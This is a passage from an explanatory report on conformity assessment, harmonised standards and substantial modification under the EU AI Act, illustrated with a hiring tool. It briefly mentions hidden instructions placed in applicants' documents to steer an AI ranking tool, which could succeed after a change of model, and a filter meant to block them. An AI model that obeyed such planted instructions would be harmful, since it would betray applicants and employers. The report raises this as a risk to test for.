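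A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning before release, give the document to the authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. Under the 2026 amendment, the database entry must still name the condition the provider relies on, but the provider no longer has to summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the system. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that a provider considers its tool "preparatory", but not why. The Act still requires more of these providers than New York City's Local Law 144 requires of employers that consider their tools exempt.

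### Safety components after the 2026 amendment

The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not explain what a safety function was. According to the recitals of the EU's amendment, this vagueness could lead to systems being classified as high-risk without good reason.

A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Under a new Article 6(1a), a system does not fulfil a safety function if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

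A modern lift might contain two AI systems. One uses a camera to stop the doors from closing on a passenger, which is plainly a safety function. The other predicts where the lift will be called next, to shorten waiting times. Under Article 6(1b), a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is to optimise performance. The second system therefore also counts if a faulty prediction could make the lift move while someone is stepping out.

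The amendment therefore narrows the definition less than the list of exclusions suggests. It also means the manufacturer has to do part of the risk assessment, working out what a failure could lead to, before it can classify the system.

Under another new rule, if a product needs a third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, that assessment does not make the product's AI component high-risk.

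### Which procedure applies

Article 43 assigns each type of high-risk system to a procedure:

| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exams, credit and asylum | Internal control by the provider (Annex VI) |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
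| Biometrics in all other cases | Notified body (Annex VII) |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | The procedure in the product law, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and now machinery | The sector's own rules |

*Common specifications* are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Unless more standards appear or the Commission adopts common specifications, companies that sell biometric systems will need a notified body. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

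Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards. The 2026 amendment confirms that the manufacturer keeps this option when the product has a high-risk AI component. To use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If a product falls under both Section A and Annex III, the procedure in the product law applies.

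The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which took industrial robots and similar machines out of the Act's own procedure. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. It is less certain how much of the Act's protection against discrimination will carry over, because the Commission's mandate is to add "health and safety requirements".

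The Commission must also address overlaps between the AI Act and the product laws that remain in Section A. Where one of these laws already protects people at least as well as a particular duty in the AI Act, the Commission can limit that duty. Under the regulation, it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary act, although the date is given as 2028 in some summaries.

Article 46 allows an authority to let a system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. In an emergency, the police or civil protection services can start using a system and request permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, the services must stop using the system immediately and discard the results.

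### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI takes up less than a page and has three steps, all of which the provider performs.

The provider first verifies that its *quality management system* complies with Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures a company uses to design and test its products, manage data and risks, and assign responsibility. At the software firm, the examiner might ask who may approve a new version of the file reader, then check whether that person approved the last one. Since the 2026 amendment, all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies can comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. Previously, only the very smallest could.

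The provider then examines the technical documentation to see whether the system meets each requirement. For Article 9, the examiner would look for the list of hazards, the thresholds the firm set before testing, the test results, and the reasons for accepting the residual risk. Suppose that, according to the file, the reader handled 300 scans without losing a page, which just meets the firm's threshold of 1%. A good examiner would ask whether those scans included phone photos, since applicants send them.

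In the last step, the provider checks that the design process and the plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. For example, if the documentation describes a filter against hidden text, the provider should confirm that the version on sale contains it.

Annex VI does not require new tests, a separate report or an examiner who had no part in building the system, so the engineer who wrote the file reader could also check its documentation. A sensible firm would choose someone else and let that person run a few additional tests.

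### Assessment by a notified body

The procedure in Annex VII covers most of the same requirements, but an independent organisation, called a notified body, makes the decision. For example, a company that sells a system for recognising wanted people in a crowd applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another.

The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision. It also examines the technical documentation, for which it can get full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary. It may ask for more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

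If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate that is valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products under Annex I. The body can renew it after a reassessment. If the system fails, the body must explain why in detail. A provider whose training data were inadequate must retrain the system before applying again. It could then try a different notified body, but these bodies must tell one another about refusals, so the provider should find it hard to get a more lenient assessment.

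After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically. It can also run additional tests and visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems. If the system no longer complies, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

A notified body that assessed the ranking tool could run its own scans through the file reader and find the dropped pages. But it is required to run tests only if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, and a neat report on 300 office scans might.

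The 2026 amendment changed who is responsible for some of these assessments. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, as well as systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust notified bodies with doing the work on its behalf, and the provider pays for it.

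This will probably affect few systems, mostly biometric ones. The AI Office's responsibility for a developer's own systems excludes regulated products, and most Annex III uses need no third-party assessment. If a large AI developer sold a ranking tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would still assess it under internal control. The software firm in the example licenses its model from another company, so a national authority supervises it.

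### From assessment to sale

After completing internal control with a positive result, the software firm signs an *EU declaration of conformity*. The declaration identifies the tool and the firm, and lists any harmonised standards the firm relied on. It states that the tool complies with the AI Act and, because the tool processes personal data, with data protection law, and that the firm issues the declaration under its "sole responsibility". The firm has to keep the declaration up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

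The firm then adds the *CE marking*, which shows that a product meets the EU rules requiring the mark. Because the tool is software, the marking can be digital, for example on a screen that users can easily open. If a notified body assessed the system, that body's identification number follows the letters "CE". The ranking tool's marking has no such number, which is its only indication that no outsider assessed the tool, and few employers are likely to notice.

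Before the first sale, the firm registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's intended purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions must list known risks and measured accuracy, so an applicant who knows the name of the tool that ranked her can look these up. The entry does not include the risk assessment or the test reports.

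A city council that buys the tool must also register its use, with summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and of any data protection impact assessment. A private employer does not have to register. Entries are less accessible for systems used in policing, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section of the database, and for critical infrastructure systems, which go into national registers.

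Nobody has to approve any of these documents, so the firm can start selling the tool as soon as it has completed the assessment, signed the declaration and registered.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said this was mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

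The Act will apply to systems already on sale before its duties begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. According to the amendment's recitals, this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model once one has been lawfully sold. If the software firm sells the tool to a single employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others for years without a conformity assessment.

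This rule spares companies from reassessing old products, but it favours companies that release their products sooner. It may also discourage improvements, because a firm that replaces a faulty file reader in 2028 has to consider whether the change is significant enough to bring the whole tool under the Act. The exemption may not last long for tools built on language models, since their providers often change the model.

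Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

### The supply of notified bodies

An organisation becomes a notified body for AI only after a state's *notifying authority* has examined it and designated it for particular kinds of systems. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for these kinds, including separate ones for remote biometric identification, systems that process images, generative AI and "Agentic AI". A body with expertise in medical images therefore cannot assess chatbots unless its designation covers them.

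It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the Act by late 2026, but probably few, because many states lacked an authority that could designate one. States had until 2 August 2025 to set up both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had done so, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had appointed one authority, proposed a law or made an announcement, and six had no authority. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* by TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's large testing companies.

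Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the testing company DEKRA obtained accreditation for biometric AI from the Dutch accreditation council. DEKRA says it is the first to do so. Accreditation confirms that an organisation is competent, but a state must still designate it before it can issue certificates under the Act.

For regulated products, the Act temporarily lets existing notified bodies, such as those for medical devices, assess the AI requirements. These bodies must have shown that they meet conditions including some on independence and technical competence, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If so, it will expire about six months before the duties for these products begin, so the bodies will need the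 new designation.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, sees the same problem. It warns that its members may need an entirely new designation and complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused. In October 2025, it had already warned that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members earn money from assessments and would like an easier path to designation, but the figures on missing authorities support their complaint.

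### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act does not require anyone outside the firm to examine the ranking tool before people's jobs depend on it. The firm assesses its own product and loses sales if the product fails the assessment. It also chose the thresholds, ran the tests and wrote the documentation. If it overlooked the dropped pages in its risk assessment, it will probably overlook them again in the conformity assessment.

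Applicants can't easily report problems later, because the welder whose second page disappeared gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant. This may also help explain why New York City received so few complaints about hiring tools.

Whether a provider needs an outside assessor depends largely on whether its field had notified bodies before the AI Act, rather than on the severity of the possible harm. A camera that controls lift doors goes through a procedure designed around notified bodies, which lifts already had. A system that helps to decide asylum applications goes through internal control; asylum, like hiring, had no notified bodies. Recital 125 of the Act refers to certifiers' experience in product safety and presents the limited role of third parties as suitable for "an initial phase".

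Defenders of self-assessment point to its lower cost. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A supporting study by the think tank CEPS and several consultancies estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These are still among the best-known estimates, but they predate the final text of the Act and the spread of tools built on large language models.

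If the figures are roughly right, the quality management system, which a company needs under either procedure, costs at least 25 times as much as the highest estimate for verification, so the outside assessor's fee is not the main expense. Delay could also be more expensive than the fee, because a small firm that waits six months for an appointment with a notified body earns nothing from the product in the meantime.

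Providers could wait a long time for a certificate. Suppose ten notified bodies each had five teams able to assess hiring tools, and each team needed six weeks per tool. Together they could assess about 430 tools a year, so if 2,000 tools needed certificates at the same time, the last provider would wait more than four years. The notified bodies would be under pressure to work faster, and hurried assessments might be little better than self-assessments.

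The argument from expertise is more mixed. The firm knows its file reader better than an outside assessor who studies the documents for six weeks, but it does not necessarily know much about discrimination. Interviews by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights suggest that few companies do. Notified bodies may not fill this gap, because many come from product safety and have little more experience with rights than the firms they would assess.

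Outside assessors also have a conflict of interest, since the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. They can miss serious faults. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland was auditing its quality system. The French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, test the implants or inspect the company's business records. It had to act only if there were signs of a problem. The AI Act gives notified bodies wider powers to test, but a provider may still deceive an assessor who starts from the provider's own documents.

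The remaining defence is that enforcement after release can replace a check before it. A market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, have a non-compliant system withdrawn, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a software firm with a turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €120,000, which is less than the study's lowest estimate of the cost of a new quality management system. Losing the European market would hurt such a firm far more than the fine, but that prospect deters it only if it expects somebody to check.

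States that have been slow to set up notifying authorities have often been slow to set up market surveillance authorities too. Where both are missing, the firm's own examination is the only one. This weakens the case for self-assessment, whose defenders argue that there are too few notified bodies for outside checks before release and that authorities can intervene afterwards.

Germany's TÜV organisations will offer companies a joint voluntary certification for AI from 2027, after a pilot with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a care advice service, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. In a TÜV survey, 73% of respondents considered such independent certificates important, though the association has an interest in that result. The providers that most need an outside check may also be the least likely to pay for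 one.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and the other uses that now fall under internal control. It must take into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. Notified bodies are now so scarce that making every provider use one would probably do more to block sales than to improve products. Self-assessment is therefore a reasonable way to start.

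The Commission will need evidence to decide when that should end. The authorities could collect it fairly cheaply by testing a random sample of hiring tools from the EU database each year and comparing the results with the providers' own. If they tested 50 tools and found serious undisclosed faults in ten, then probably between about 9% and 31% of all registered tools would have such faults (95% confidence interval). Even 9% would be a strong argument for outside assessment.

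## What do technical standards settle?

Under internal control, the software firm decides whether its ranking tool has "an appropriate level of accuracy" and meets the Act's other loosely worded requirements. A *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested, can replace some of this wording with specific instructions. Providers that follow one gain a legal advantage once its reference is published in the EU's Official Journal. By late 2026, only one such standard supported the requirements for high-risk systems, and it covers a company's procedures rather than the safety or fairness of its products.

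### How a standard gains legal force

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent its first request for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards institutes. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

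A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national institutes. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but do not write the text or vote on it.

A finished draft goes to *public enquiry*, in which the national institutes collect comments and vote. The enquiry for the first AI standard took 12 weeks. Another 17 organisations, including trade unions and a network of equality bodies, could comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The committee then normally revises the draft, and the institutes hold a formal vote on the final text.

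CEN and CENELEC can now publish the standard, but it still has no legal effect. The European Commission first assesses whether it fulfils the request and gives the protection the Act requires. According to the checklist the Commission described to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, a standard should, among other things, leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and have reproducible tests. An instruction to test a file reader on "enough" scans would probably fail this check, while one that specifies 300 scans from 20 kinds of scanner would probably pass.

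If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### What the presumption of conformity does

Normally, if an inspector doubts that the software firm's test procedures satisfy the Act, the firm has to show that they do. But if the firm follows a harmonised standard that covers the point, the inspector has to show that they do not. This reversal of the burden of proof is called the *presumption of conformity*.

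The European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024) applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a firm can look up which articles the standard covers. An authority can also disprove the presumption. Article 82 lets the authority order corrective measures when a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system meets every requirement.

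Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the firm may write its own procedures and explain in its documentation how they satisfy the Act. But the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that following a standard can in practice be the only way for a company to demonstrate compliance. Unlike a large developer, the software firm probably cannot pay lawyers and engineers to defend a different method, so for small companies the standard may work much like a legal requirement.

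### EN 18286, the first standard for the Act

EN 18286:2026 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and the formal vote ended on 11 June, according to a catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC standard. The Commission published the reference to the standard on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation.

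Under the Commission's request, the standard had to cover the whole list in Article 17. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for design, testing, data management and risk management. It also needs procedures for monitoring systems after release, reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities and keeping records, and it must assign responsibility for each task. The standard sets no separate requirements for small companies, although Smith reports that the drafters tried to avoid demands that would not suit them.

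The annex reportedly lists only Article 17(1), which contains the list of procedures, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. A firm should check the annex before relying on the standard for anything else.

EN 18286 makes the first step of internal control easier, because the firm can check its quality management system against detailed clauses. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", but a firm with good procedures can still release a bad product. Suppose a new version of the file reader is ready. A developer writes a test plan, a colleague runs the tests, and a named manager compares the results with the firm's threshold, signs the release and files the records. An assessor could confirm every step. But if the plan includes only flat office scans, the firm will follow its procedure and still release a reader that drops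 pages from phone photos.

The same problem arises with fairness. The firm could follow a procedure for comparing the selection rates of men and women every month while the gap stays the same. Smith explains that "quality" in the standard means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act, so a firm that ignored such a gap could hardly say that its system was working well. But the firm cannot use the standard to decide how large a gap is too large. Following the standard also does not give the firm a presumption of conformity with Article 9, even though the standard requires a risk management procedure.

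This is a limit of Article 17 more than a fault in the standard. Procedures are still worth having, because if the firm records which version of the file reader passed which tests, it can find out much faster when the pages began to disappear and which applicants this affected.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute

Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard published in December 2023. But the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

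ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which the organisation manages in pursuit of its own objectives. The Act concerns harm to other people. For example, the software firm might treat the dropped pages as a risk of losing customers and judge it small because applicants rarely find out. Under the Act, the firm has to count the lost interviews whether or not anyone complains. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to consider effects on individuals and society, so a conscientious user would count them too, but the standard and the Act still have different aims.

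Smith also mentions that an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 can select its safeguards from a list, while a harmonised standard may not give the provider the same freedom.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The work behind it is still useful, since many of the records and responsibilities will be similar. The draft of EN 18286 included notes for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 and an annex comparing the structure of the two standards.

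### The standards still in preparation

The other standards cover more of what determines whether a system is safe and fair, but none of them gave a presumption of conformity in October 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Main articles | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | German comment period closed on 11 November |
| prEN 18229, in parts | Trustworthiness: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | 12 to 15 | In preparation; not harmonised by October |
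| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | German comment period closed on 15 July; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | English draft dated November |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In preparation; not harmonised by October |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In preparation; not harmonised by October |

A separate technical report will explain how the standards fit together. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, it will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

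The gap matters most to the software firm in risk management and bias. The firm can already follow a standard when it decides who must approve a test, but it has only drafts to help it decide what the test should measure. Under the draft on risk management, the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable.

### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by August 2025, according to another article by Smith. One reason for the delay is that the international standards did not fit. Smith writes that in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office pointed out that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. The proposal for what became EN 18286 won approval only in October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's first request.

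About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found that some technical requirements had the wrong level of detail, and that the structure, scope and relationship of the standards needed work. Correcting these problems takes time in a committee that works by consensus, particularly one with so many participants.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on these drafts, and the public enquiry would go ahead as usual. But if the enquiry's result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standards without a formal vote.

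This saves time but removes a round of corrections. For example, a disability organisation might point out during the enquiry that a proposed test for bias would miss most problems with screen readers. If the national institutes approve the draft anyway and there is no formal vote, the committee will deal with the comment only in the next version. Meanwhile, providers could gain a presumption of conformity from a test with a known gap, unless the Commission noticed the gap and refused to publish the reference. EN 18286, however, did go through a formal vote.

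The boards wanted the standards available by the end of 2026, but they will miss that target for cybersecurity at least. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its reference in the Official Journal. If the risk management standard took as long, counting from the end of the German comment period, its reference would appear in early August 2027. Providers of recruitment tools would then have about four months to apply it before their duties begin on 2 December. Skipping the vote could give them a little longer, while an unfavourable assessment by the Commission could mean the standard isn't ready before their duties begin.

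### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission can write common specifications if the standards are late or inadequate, including when they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Like the standards, these specifications create a presumption of conformity, but they are less voluntary because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

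In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications, but said it would reconsider them if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, which is quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, since writing common specifications would require much of the technical expertise that JTC 21 already has, and companies may be more willing to follow rules that their own engineers helped to write. But this argument weakens the longer the standards take, because providers cannot follow them until they are finished.

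### Who should write the rules?

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the drafting of AI standards. It argued that large technology companies dominate the process and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent.

One objection to technical standards is that they let private bodies decide questions of fundamental rights. Even a number that looks technical can involve such a decision. For example, whoever sets the minimum sample size for a bias test decides how much discrimination is likely to go unnoticed. A standard might require at least 50 suitable applicants from each group, or at least 250. With only 50, the margin of error is so wide that a tool could overlook a much larger share of suitable disabled applicants than of others without the test clearly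 showing it, but a test with 250 is far more expensive.

The Commission replies that it monitors the drafting and reviews the result, and that governments and the Parliament can object. The EU's Court of Justice requires this supervision. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and pointed to the Commission's role in initiating, managing and monitoring them. The reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody controls the standards bodies, but it is less convincing on choices like 50 or 250. The Commission compares the standard with the Act, which requires only "sufficiently representative" data, so either number might pass.

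The dispute over industry's influence is harder to settle. The Commission says a survey of JTC 21 launched in March 2025 showed that more than half of the experts were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent. It also argues that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. An association of small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

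These facts are relevant, but a group with most of the experts does not necessarily have most of the influence. A large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years. The EU gives a combined total of about €4.2 million a year to the four officially recognised organisations for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, and this has to cover standards of every kind. The Commission's own evaluation found that long procedures and costs still make it hard for such organisations to participate. The term "independents" is also ambiguous, because a self-employed consultant may have AI companies as clients.

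Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the list of experts there shows only which national institute appointed each one. Under the code of conduct for meetings, participants should not reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission objects that experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a requirement that would exclude the companies that make AI systems. That is a sound argument against copying the rule in full, but a committee could still publish each expert's employer and main clients without excluding anyone. Publishing minutes is more difficult, since experts may speak less openly about their companies' technical problems if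 competitors and journalists can read what they said.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she suggested that the Commission use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more open. Her office announced the suggestion two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her suggestions are not binding. The Commission regards the bodies' rules of procedure as their own internal matter, but it has some leverage because it writes the requests for standards and pays for part of the work.

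Access to the finished texts is also disputed. National institutes sell standards, and the income helps to fund the system. Critics object that people should not have to pay to read the law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards at issue, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, and these should now include EN 18286.

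The Commission interprets the ruling as excluding drafts, minutes and lists of participants, because these have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to documents about the drafting process. A rejected applicant can therefore ask to read the standard for the firm's quality management, but has no clear right to learn who argued for its wording.

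## When must an assessment be repeated?

A test result applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose on one group of people. Any of these can change after release. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Some results go out of date even without such a change.

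### How results lose their force

The estimate of five lost interviews a year was based on the employer receiving 400 scanned CVs. If the employer starts recruiting through job fairs and receives 1,200 scans, the same faulty file reader will cause 15 lost interviews a year. Nobody has modified the tool, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply.

A supplier can also disrupt a system by improving one component. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses the estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first system's supplier recalibrates it on data from more recent patients, the risk scores may become more accurate for elderly people. But the other two systems may then receive scores unlike those they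 were tested on, and the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody changed it.

Users find new uses for a system gradually. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Their use of the assistant is now close to high-risk, though no one decided that it should be.

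### Substantial modifications and planned changes

Article 3(23) of the Act covers only changes "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". If such a change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the intended purpose, the Act treats the result as a new system. However, Schnurr points to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. If the software firm changes only its ranking formula, it can keep its earlier tests of the file reader.

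Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A useful plan states what may change, which tests the new version must pass and what result would stop its release. A plan to "improve the model regularly" would be of little use because it would not exclude any result.

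Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the original assessment, since a broader one leaves fewer changes to reassess later. The firm assesses the ranking tool through internal control, so it also approves its own plan.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for medical AI. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA can insist on narrower limits before authorising the plan. A notified body could do the same for a medical device in Europe, but nobody outside the firm does it for a hiring tool.

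### Three changes to the ranking tool

Suppose the firm plans to retrain the tool every January on the previous year's applications. Its plan allows a new version only if the true positive rates for women and men stay within five percentage points of those in the original assessment. A fall from 80% to 78% for women would be within the limit, but if the rate fell to 70% and the firm released that version anyway, the firm would probably need a new conformity assessment. The limit works only if the tests include at least about 250 suitable women and 250 suitable men.

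The plan should compare each version with the one originally assessed. If the plan instead allowed a fall of two points from the previous version, the rate could drop from 80% to 70% in five years without breaking the limit. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though he warns that this would add to providers' work.

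Replacing the underlying language model is a bigger change. It could reverse the direction of the tool's bias, as the experiment with Black and white names on 14 models suggests, and a hidden instruction that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Schnurr thinks the need to repeat the assessment depends on whether the original one anticipated the replacement. The firm could try to plan for "any later model that passes our tests", but it would have to specify tests for accuracy, fairness and attacks that suit a model nobody has seen. Without such a plan, it should assume the change is substantial. It should also license a fixed version of the model, so the supplier cannot replace it without notice.

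The clearest case is using a hiring tool for promotions. Schnurr imagines a retailer that bought a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and then uses it to assess its own employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records. The Act lists promotion separately from recruitment, so the intended purpose has changed, even if the code has not. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, or changes the scoring weights through the vendor's settings, because the risks may change while the purpose stays roughly the same.

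Schnurr wants the Commission to publish examples of changes that do and don't require a new assessment, and to exempt routine updates so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series he wrote for, and they would benefit from a narrow rule. But his argument is sound for repairs like a better file reader, which the firm should not have to delay.

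### When the employer makes the change

If the employer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified tool and must arrange the new conformity assessment. The firm is no longer the provider of that system but remains responsible for the versions its other customers use.

The firm must still give the employer the documentation, information and testing access required of an original provider. The European Union's 2026 amendment also made failure to do so subject to the same fines as a breach of a provider's other main duties.

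Unlike a chatbot company, the software firm probably cannot avoid this duty by forbidding high-risk uses, because its tool is already high-risk. Component suppliers' separate duty to make a written agreement has no such exemption, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that has validly excluded high-risk uses could still be required to help as a supplier.

The Act also does not seem to require the employer to tell the firm about the change. The firm might not learn that its tool now decides promotions until a rejected employee complains.

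### What makes an updated system the same system?

The rule on substantial modification raises the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces its planks one by one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act already mostly answers this question for AI, because it identifies a system by its purpose and by what counts as working properly, not by its parts.

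Ferrario builds on a theory of artefacts by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. In his version, an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same:

- its function, such as ranking job applicants
- its *trustworthiness profile*, the list of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explanations, with a way to measure each
- its *trustworthiness level*, a summary of how well it currently meets them

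Ferrario applies this to a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease starts to affect mainly older people, so the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences by age and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. On his account, the new constraints and explanations altered the system's profile, so the clinicians are right unless the provider planned the changes.

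Requiring measurements to stay exactly the same would be too strict, since measured accuracy varies slightly from month to month. Ferrario suggests combining the measurements into one score with a few broad bands, like a car's safety rating. The provider would consider a new assessment when the score falls into a lower band. A small decline in one property would not matter if the others stayed high.

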